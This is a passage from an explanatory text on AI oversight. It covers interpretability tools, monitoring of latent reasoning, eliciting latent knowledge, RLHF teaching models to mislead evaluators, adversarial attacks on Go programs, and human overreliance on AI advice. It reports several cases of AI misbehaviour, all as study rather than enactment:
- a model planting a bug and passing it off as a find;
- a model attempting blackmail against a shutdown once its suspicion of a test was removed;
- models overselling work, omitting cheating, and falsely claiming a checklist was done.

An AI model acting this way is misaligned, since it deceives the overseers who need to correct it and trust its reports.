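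*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is present. There may be millions of features. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ),

where *ĥ* is the sum above and no *a* can be negative. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features at once, so on any given text nearly all the *a*'s are zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Afterwards a person, or another language model, reads the texts that activated a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. If all of them are about missed rent, the label might be "rent arrears".

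Circuit tracing also shows how features affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the parts of the model that process each token separately, and kept the parts that move information between tokens. For a given prompt, they calculated which features strengthened or weakened which others, and how these effects led to the next word. Then they removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand to make the diagram small enough to read.

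The diagram describes the stand-in, so the researchers had to test it on the real model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the diagram, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", alongside a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the feature labels before measuring these effects. The swap is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses the information about Texas as well as containing it.

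Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### How a model added 36 and 59

When people add 36 and 59 on paper, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. To see what Claude 3.5 Haiku's features were for, researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then traced 36 + 59 and found that the model used two parallel paths instead of the paper method.

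One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 activated a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. Because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, a feature that worked like an entry in a memorised addition table indicated that the sum ended in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

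The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They had traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features active, so asking in words had not made the model switch to the school method it described.

The model's explanation is false, but calling it a lie would go too far. To lie, the model would need to represent its real method and give a different one in order to mislead, and nothing in the diagram suggests that it did either. Lindsey and colleagues offer a simpler account, that training taught the model to add and separately taught it to imitate the explanations people write, so it could learn to explain sums without drawing on how it does them.

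This is a good reason to distrust a model that explains its decision afterwards. If a loan officer asks the bank's model why it refused someone, the reply may just be the kind of reason banks usually give, and it may sound equally sincere whether the model's aims are good or bad. It is a weaker reason to distrust chains of thought, because the model tested gave its answer in one word and explained it later. A model that writes out each step before answering may depend on those steps.

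### Words that a model is ready to say

Building a diagram for every prompt is slow. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a faster method in July 2026. It looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it ever does. The method, which they call the Jacobian lens, works like this:

- Take the activations at one layer and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the model's final layer, both for the current token and for all later ones.
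- Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a single table of numbers, *J*, for that layer.
- For a new text, multiply the activations *h* by *J*, and then by *W*, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token.

The scores are therefore *WJh*, apart from some rescaling, and a researcher reads the highest-scoring words. The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. An effect that remains after averaging over a thousand prompts is closer to a general disposition to produce the word.

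Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction in the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 ranked the new answer first in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

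The lens also picked up calculations unrelated to the text a model was writing. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it did so, "nine" appeared partway through the layers and "seven" in later ones. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

In one of the examples relevant to oversight, Opus 4.6, a later model, failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything that sounded deceptive.

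In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Removing those directions may have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, but the result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on a suspicion that it was being tested.

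### What the words leave out

These word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues tried to find out what the rest does. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently had a second record of the language, which the swap did not change.

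In another case, the model continued passages with lines of a fixed width and broke each line in about the right place, which requires keeping count of the characters. No numbers appeared in the readout, but they did when the researchers asked the model how long the line was.

The researchers think the words matter for reporting and flexible reasoning but are not necessary for well-practised tasks. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, across many layers, the model became nearly unable to answer two-step factual questions, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working. This fits the view that the chain of thought serves as working memory.

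Misconduct can be well practised too, which is a problem for an overseer. If training has rewarded a bank's model thousands of times for favouring this quarter's figures, the model may now do so as automatically as it breaks a line of text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim that watching the readout is enough to monitor a model.

They also list some simpler problems. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (a malicious instruction hidden in text that a model reads) comes out as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. At some positions, the top words make no sense to anyone. These words could be noise or a real concept with no name.

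Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens needs access to the weights, so outside auditors who can only question a model can't use it.

### Models that reason without tokens

Some small research models already use *latent reasoning*, which Korbak and colleagues worried about. Instead of writing out a reasoning step, these models feed the numbers from their last layer straight back in as the next input, and after a few rounds they write the answer. This leaves no reasoning text to read. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor could still catch such a model relying on a hint.

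They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the model changed its answer to match the hint, they counted it as having relied on the hint. The hint was always correct. A wrong hint would have made the monitor's job too easy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer as the user had almost certainly copied it. The monitor instead had to distinguish copying a correct answer from reaching it unaided, using only the version with the hint.

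The models mostly ignored the hints at first, or even did worse with them, so the researchers trained them further until they used them. They scored each monitor by the chance that it rates a random case of copying as more suspicious than a random case without copying. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For probes that read the activations while the model wrote its answer, the averages were:

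| How the model reasons | Maths, familiar set | Maths, new set | Everyday questions, familiar set | Everyday questions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent, trained on the final result (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent, trained step by step (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

(The figures for the familiar sets follow from the reported changes between the two sets.)

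On maths problems, it made little difference whether the model reasoned in words. Monitors that read the written steps depended mainly on whether copying the user's suggestion left a visible contradiction. In 79% of the maths cases where the model copied, its working reached a different number from its answer, compared with 4% of the other cases. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever the user had suggested, so the text showed much less evidence of copying.

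The researchers also tried turning the latent steps back into words. On maths, a general-purpose method that applies the model's own word table to its hidden numbers worked about as well as reading written steps. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did worse. On everyday questions, it produced the same empty phrase about "People" for every step, which shows that a decoder can always return readable text and still give an overseer no information.

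These results on activations are encouraging, but Ferreira and colleagues had plenty of labelled examples of the exact behaviour they wanted to catch, which they had trained into the models. A bank that doesn't know what its model is doing wrong has no such examples. On new everyday questions, the probe for SIM-CoT dropped from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, and testing only on the familiar set would have missed this. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights, and none was trying to avoid detection. Other studies that Ferreira and colleagues cite found that probes can be deliberately fooled.

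### Whose labels?

All of these methods ultimately rely on human words. A probe tests for something a researcher has already named, and the Jacobian lens can only choose from a list of tokens that came from human writing. A sparse autoencoder seems more promising because nobody chooses its features in advance, but a feature is of little use to an overseer until somebody understands it.

Features do not capture all of a model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues include "error nodes" in their diagrams to represent the difference between the real model and their stand-in, and they cannot interpret these nodes. The difference can be large. In 2024 OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the model then performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had evidently lost information that was useful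 to the model. Some of it may be ordinary concepts that a bigger autoencoder would pick up, and some may not split into separate features at all.

A feature can also have a convincing label that is wrong. The feature that helped add 6 and 9 in the sum above was also active elsewhere, including in references to articles in the journal *Polymer*. There the model was adding 36, the volume number, to 1959 to predict the year of publication, 1995. Someone who had seen only those examples might well have labelled the feature "journal references". The researchers confirmed that it was doing addition by swapping in the feature for 9 and 9, which changed the predicted year to 1998. They could work this out because people already have the concept of addition.

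Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that most activated a given neuron seemed to share an obvious theme, but that theme seemed to change when the researchers used a different collection of texts.

Even if an autoencoder did find the bank model's spending rhythm, the person labelling it would see a few dozen account statements with nothing obvious in common. They might call the feature "bank statements", which is true but useless, or dismiss it as noise.

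### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for human concepts we want to teach machines and for machine concepts we need to learn. They argue that familiar labels encourage researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from ours.

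One objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't address how somebody grasps the concept in the first place, and they admit that naming a concept is different from understanding it.

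The method adds one new token to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. Each training prompt contains the new token and comes with a better and a worse response, so the token comes to mean whatever separates the two.

In two of their three small tests, they taught the model a human concept. In one, they asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number. Its guesses varied far more when the prompt included a new word for "diverse".

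The third test, the one relevant to oversight, tried to capture the model's own preferences in a new word. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained the word to represent the difference between its highest- and lowest-scored answers. Gemma gave an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good". Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma scored its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the first request and 3.2 for the second.

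This shows that the model responds to the word roughly as intended. No one had to learn anything from it, and the researchers described what they saw in existing words such as "effusive". The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves came closer to learning a machine's concept, even without a word for it.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), some of the same researchers ask the model to explain a new word, for instance by listing synonyms. The model may invent an answer, as Claude did about how it adds, so they check the explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The explanation passes if the model then behaves the same way. This is a sensible test, but an explanation can pass it without making sense to a person. The researchers found what they call "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that have the right effect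 on the model although people see no connection in meaning.

### The guarded diamond

Even if all these tools worked well and a model's internals contained the answer to an overseer's question, overseers would still need a way to get a truthful answer out of the model when nobody can check it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem through a story about a diamond in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

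An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes a plan of action and predicts what the cameras will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it shows the diamond still there at the end. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may well have to represent the thief and the picture, so its internals may well contain the information that the diamond is gone.

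The people therefore train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

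| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can supply the right answer only in the first two rows, where the two reporters agree. Training therefore rewards both equally and gives no reason to expect that it will produce the translator. It may even favour the other reporter. If people sometimes train on a case like the third without realising it, they will mark "yes" as correct and penalise the translator's correct answer.

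Researchers could stage a few thefts of the third kind, so that they know the truth in those cases. This would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows about the staged tricks. That reporter would still output "yes" when a thief used a trick nobody had thought of.

### Ways out, and how they fail

In the report, one researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, and another tries to imagine a plausible predictor for which that training would still produce a human simulator. One such case is enough to reject the proposal.

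One proposal is to give people more sensors, and AI assistants to analyse the footage, so that they can label harder cases correctly. The simulator can then copy what a viewer with this help would believe. This is an improvement because that viewer is wrong in fewer cases. But training may have given the predictor an understanding of the world that people and their assistants could not match even after years of research, so the viewer would still be wrong in some cases.

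Another proposal is to favour the simplest or fastest reporter. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so looking it up ought to be easier than simulating a human. This would fail if the predictor had no neat concept of a diamond and tracked, say, only atoms. Translating its data about atoms into a claim about the diamond might then take a lot of computation, while a rough model of a human viewer could take little, particularly if the predictor already contained one. The proposal looks much better if Wentworth is right, in the dispute over natural abstractions, that concepts like "diamond" have short counterparts inside capable systems.

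A third idea is to ask many related questions and penalise contradictions, such as saying both that the diamond is in the vault and that someone is carrying it down the street. But a person fooled by the video would also answer consistently, because their beliefs all fit with the diamond being in the vault.

None of these counterexamples comes from a real system, and Christiano and his co-authors don't claim that any of them is likely. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, because they did not want to depend on guesses about how future models will turn out. There is more reason to hope for a method that usually works, and most of the experiments since then have tested methods of that kind.

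Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a language model's activations for a direction that behaves like truth, without telling the search which statements were true. They took pairs of opposite statements and looked for a probe whose two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, made

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

as small as possible. The first part is small if the two add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe commits itself to one of them. The probes found this way were often good at telling true statements from false ones. However, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many other things satisfy the same formula. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to each text, the method could end up detecting what Alice thought. This is very close to the human simulator, and it happened in an actual model.

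Mallen and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result. They trained models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. Probes fitted on Alice's questions could often still find the right answer in the activations when the model was giving Bob's wrong one. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the two settings, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was fitted on. But the questions involved things that people could check and had names for, so the experiment provides little evidence about a predictor that represents the world in terms of something other than diamonds.

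If such a predictor had learned to use language, the Jacobian lens might help, and an overseer might see "stolen" in the readout while the video looked normal. But the lens picks out concepts by their effect on what the model is likely to say. If the model has learned in training to say what a viewer would believe, the readout could contain the viewer's beliefs as well as the model's own, and the overseer would still have to tell them apart.

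ARC has since put much of its effort into an approach that needs no translation. Researchers would study cases where people trust that the diamond is safe, and explain why the predictor predicts that the camera will show it. Normally the reason is that the diamond is there. If the predictor makes the same prediction on a new occasion for some other reason, the overseer gets a warning, even if nobody can say what that reason is. The bank could use something similar to flag a refusal that had an unusual cause, even if it could not identify the spending rhythm as that cause. This would help only if the rhythm had not already influenced the decisions the bank trusted. The method would also flag harmless novelties, and it needs a far more complete explanation of a model's workings than Lindsey and colleagues could give for a single prompt.

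## How does a wrong conclusion pass human review?

When nobody can tell from the model's internals why it refused a loan, the bank depends on a loan officer to judge whether the decision seems right. Even a conscientious officer may accept a bad decision, partly because of how developers train models and partly because of how people treat advice that is usually good.

### Training for approval

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The raters want correct answers, but they can only reward those that look correct to them. If a wrong answer looks right, training reinforces it, much as users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering.

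Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two small open models with about 7 billion weights each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test inputs. The evaluators saw work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

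For the questions, the researchers tried two sources of reward. One was a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was a model of preferences from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare answers from two AI systems. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a similar model for them. Evaluators in a pilot had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

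| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' share of correct answers hardly changed. (An accepted wrong answer is a miss, although Wen and colleagues call it a false positive.) In the first row, the share of evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken, counting both right and wrong answers, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. The higher figure is worse than chance, which would be 50% with only two answers to choose from.

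The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the models' mistakes had become harder to notice. Before RLHF, the question-answering model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed that something was wrong. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for its pre-RLHF counterpart.

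As a control, the researchers rewarded other models for correct answers. These models improved at the task, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the training method was otherwise the same.

The programming result is less surprising than the other two, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will naturally learn to pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues reply that this reward agreed with their evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The objection doesn't apply to the question-answering results, where the reward came from real human judgments. All three results come from small, old models and hurried reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would fool an expert.

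A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports part of the finding. It measured several kinds of misleading language, such as unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that in a test set about a marketplace, every kind of misleading language it measured became more common too. The results don't show how many readers would believe what the models wrote.

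Developers can also train some of this behaviour away. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's Llama model that share their early training. The later version agreed with users' mistakes about a tenth as often, although the internal components that the paper links to both flattery and lying had hardly changed. But flattery is easy to measure, because a researcher can take a question with a known answer, have the user assert a wrong one and count how often the model agrees. Well-argued mistakes are much harder to measure on questions that the researcher can't answer either.

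### The blind spot in Go

A reviewer who has watched a system succeed a thousand times will reasonably check it less. If the system's failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 successes in a row, the reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails less than 0.3% of the time, but only if future cases come from the same mix as past ones.

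In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. Amateurs and professionals have used it to practise and analyse positions since its release in 2019.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could use the copy's network to predict the copy's replies. It first found a way to make KataGo end the game too early when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked that trick and searched for another, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

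The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. With ten million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, so a reviewer who relied on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

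The attacker was otherwise terrible at Go and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine was an amateur one level below the top rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, and he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. He even won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. While he closed the ring, he distracted the program with moves elsewhere on the board. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him as telling reporters, "As a human, it would be quite easy to spot."

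As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in the years that experts had been using KataGo. This is probably because a good human opponent would see the ring closing, so strong players have no reason to try the trick and would rarely reach such a position by accident. KataGo would rarely have reached one in practice games against itself, either. A player who did think KataGo had misjudged a position had good reason to assume the mistake was their own. The automated search that found the weakness didn't rule out moves for looking silly. According to Engadget, it played more than a million games before it found a weakness that a person could use.

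Once people knew about the weakness, repairing it looked easy, since a human expert could explain the defence to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each of them:

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its practice games | 56% |
| Researchers ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | 42% |
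| Researchers built a Go program on a different kind of network | 78% |

(The defending program had 65,536 search steps per move in every case.)

The first repair stopped the original attacker completely, but a slightly different ring beat it. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in an earlier repaired version, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The repairs did make attacks harder to mount. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

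To a person, the different rings look much alike and are equally hard to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common, much as the chess model's version of a knight outpost didn't carry over to shuffled pieces. Tseng and colleagues suspect this happens because the programs learn by playing against themselves, since the third repair rules out the older type of network as the explanation. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may do better.

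A good record has the same limits at the bank. If the bank's model has handled 10,000 ordinary applications well, the bank has good reason to trust it with the next ordinary one. That record is much weaker evidence that the model will correctly judge an application from a fraudster who has sent it thousands of trial applications to find out which false ones it approves.

### Deferring to good advice

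The Go players who trusted KataGo over their own judgment were usually right to do so. To study when people trust AI advice too much, researchers give them a task with advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow the good advice and reject the bad. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, people follow correct advice in a share *c* of those, and they reach the right answer in a share *r* of the cases where the AI is wrong, then

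people's accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

One idea for raising *r* is to have the AI explain itself, so that a bad reason gives a wrong answer away. This worked fairly well in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time:

| Help that people received | People's accuracy |
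|---|---|
| The model's answer and its estimated probabilities | 47.0% |
| The model's answer alone | 48.5% |
| The model's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The model's answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who saw only the model's answers did worse than the model alone. With the language model's explanations, they followed 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Because 60% of the model's answers were correct, this gives the 72.5% accuracy in the table (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475). The 47.5% correction rate was the highest, but people still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

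Other experiments found less benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. People's accuracy improved because they trusted the AI more and it was often right, and the paper warns against concluding that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased people's reliance on the AI but didn't improve their average accuracy. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer people did better than the AI alone.

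*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Differences between tasks probably explain part of the conflict. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, but a loan file is incomplete. If the bank's model explains a refusal with "irregular spending suggests default", the officer can confirm that the spending is irregular but has no way to test whether it leads to default.

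Deference can be the best policy on average, which makes it hard to train out of people. A reviewer gains (1 − *a*)*r* by correcting the AI's mistakes and loses *a*(1 − *c*) by rejecting its correct answers. With the LSAT figures (*c* = 0.892 and *r* = 0.475), the gain exceeds the loss only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and reviewers behaved as before, they would score about 87%, worse than if they had accepted every answer. Real reviewers would probably adapt to a better AI, but mostly by overruling it less. A bank that noticed this pattern might sensibly tell its officers to accept all the AI's answers, and then the 5% that are wrong would all go through. If those mistakes came from an aim that the bank never set, they could all fall on the same group of applicants.

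*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile for them, or when the system makes them think before they accept an answer. But people tend to rate systems that make them think first less favourably, so a company that chooses features by user satisfaction would have a reason to drop one of the few measures that work.

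These figures don't measure tiredness, which is a separate problem from deference. An officer who has approved 99 sound decisions in a row will probably look less closely at the hundredth, however good its explanation is.

### Where checking is expensive

Reviewers also have to choose what to check, and an AI's mistakes may be concentrated in the parts they skip. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from April 2026, describes this problem in Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post relies mainly on one researcher's experience, along with other people's impressions. The researcher found that the models often oversold their work and played down problems, mostly on large tasks that no program could easily grade. They also tended to leave out difficult parts, especially when nobody could see at a glance whether those parts were finished.

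In one case the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

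In another case, several AI agents had worked separately on the same problem, and the researcher asked a model to combine their methods. One method got its good score by blatant cheating. The model described the methods without flagging this, and the researcher wasted time having it refine the combination. When the researcher asked about cheating, the model immediately identified the problem. A close reader could have worked it out from the details in the summary, but people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading closely.

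In the post, the researcher blames training more than any hidden plan. If graders can't tell whether a difficult task is complete, they will reward work that seems complete, and models will learn to produce it. Wen and colleagues demonstrated the same mechanism on a small scale. The researcher says the models didn't tell clear, deliberate lies, though one example in the post comes close. The researcher's set-up let a model stop only after it declared that it had gone through a checklist, and it sometimes declared this when it hadn't.

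An account like this can't establish how common the problem is, and the researcher acknowledges using the models in unusual ways, often on tasks at the limit of their ability and with little supervision. The models cheated in well over half of the attempts on some sets of tasks, but they probably cheat much less in ordinary programming work. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expects it to last longer where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

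According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's document on its later model Claude Mythos Preview describes it as the company's best-aligned model on nearly every measure. But the same document reports that the model cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Both results are compatible with the researcher's experience, because a company's standard tests may include few of the long, vague tasks that gave the researcher the most trouble.

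*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) also gives some support to the post's claim that a good write-up can mislead an AI reviewer. The researchers reworded the abstracts of scientific papers, and AI reviewers gave the reworded versions higher scores, even though people with advanced degrees judged the scientific meaning essentially unchanged. The study shows that an AI reviewer's score can rise without any improvement in the science, although the human check covered only six cases and 21 readers.

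It can be hard to agree on what counts as an error in research. For *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments and asked people with graduate training in the field to confirm them. These people saw the sound and flawed versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. When they didn't confirm a flaw, it was usually because they didn't think the change had made the method clearly worse. Some thought it was a reasonable alternative, for example, or that how much it mattered depended on something the description left out. The exercise was meant to check the planted flaws, not to measure how well people review research. But an ordinary reviewer would have had less to go on, with only one version and nothing highlighted.

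One reply to the Redwood post argued that honest mistakes may be more dangerous than overselling. Models oversell their work even on fairly easy tasks, so people notice and complain, which gives developers a reason to fix it. If they do fix it, the next models might sincerely try to solve hard research problems but not be good enough, and their wrong solutions could look right to people and to the models themselves.

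A wrong conclusion seems harder to detect when the model believes it. The researcher caught several of the oversold results by asking a direct question, but a model that believes its own mistake will answer the same question with a sincere and wrong "yes". Reading its internals might not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs. One possible reason is that their model had no internal record that its programs were wrong.

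Reviewers are more likely to catch honest mistakes, which can turn up anywhere, including in the parts they check, than the faults of a model that cuts corners where nobody looks. The difference is smaller if developers train the model on graders' approval, because training then keeps the mistakes that graders failed to notice, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone.

### What more care would catch

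A more careful person could have caught each mistake in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. People with no time limit supplied both the correct answers to the reading questions, working in groups of three to five, and the full sets of tests for the programs. The researchers had little choice, since they needed to know which answers were wrong, but this means that experiments of this kind can count only the errors that somebody is able to find. A closer reading of the summary would likewise have exposed the cheating in the Redwood example.

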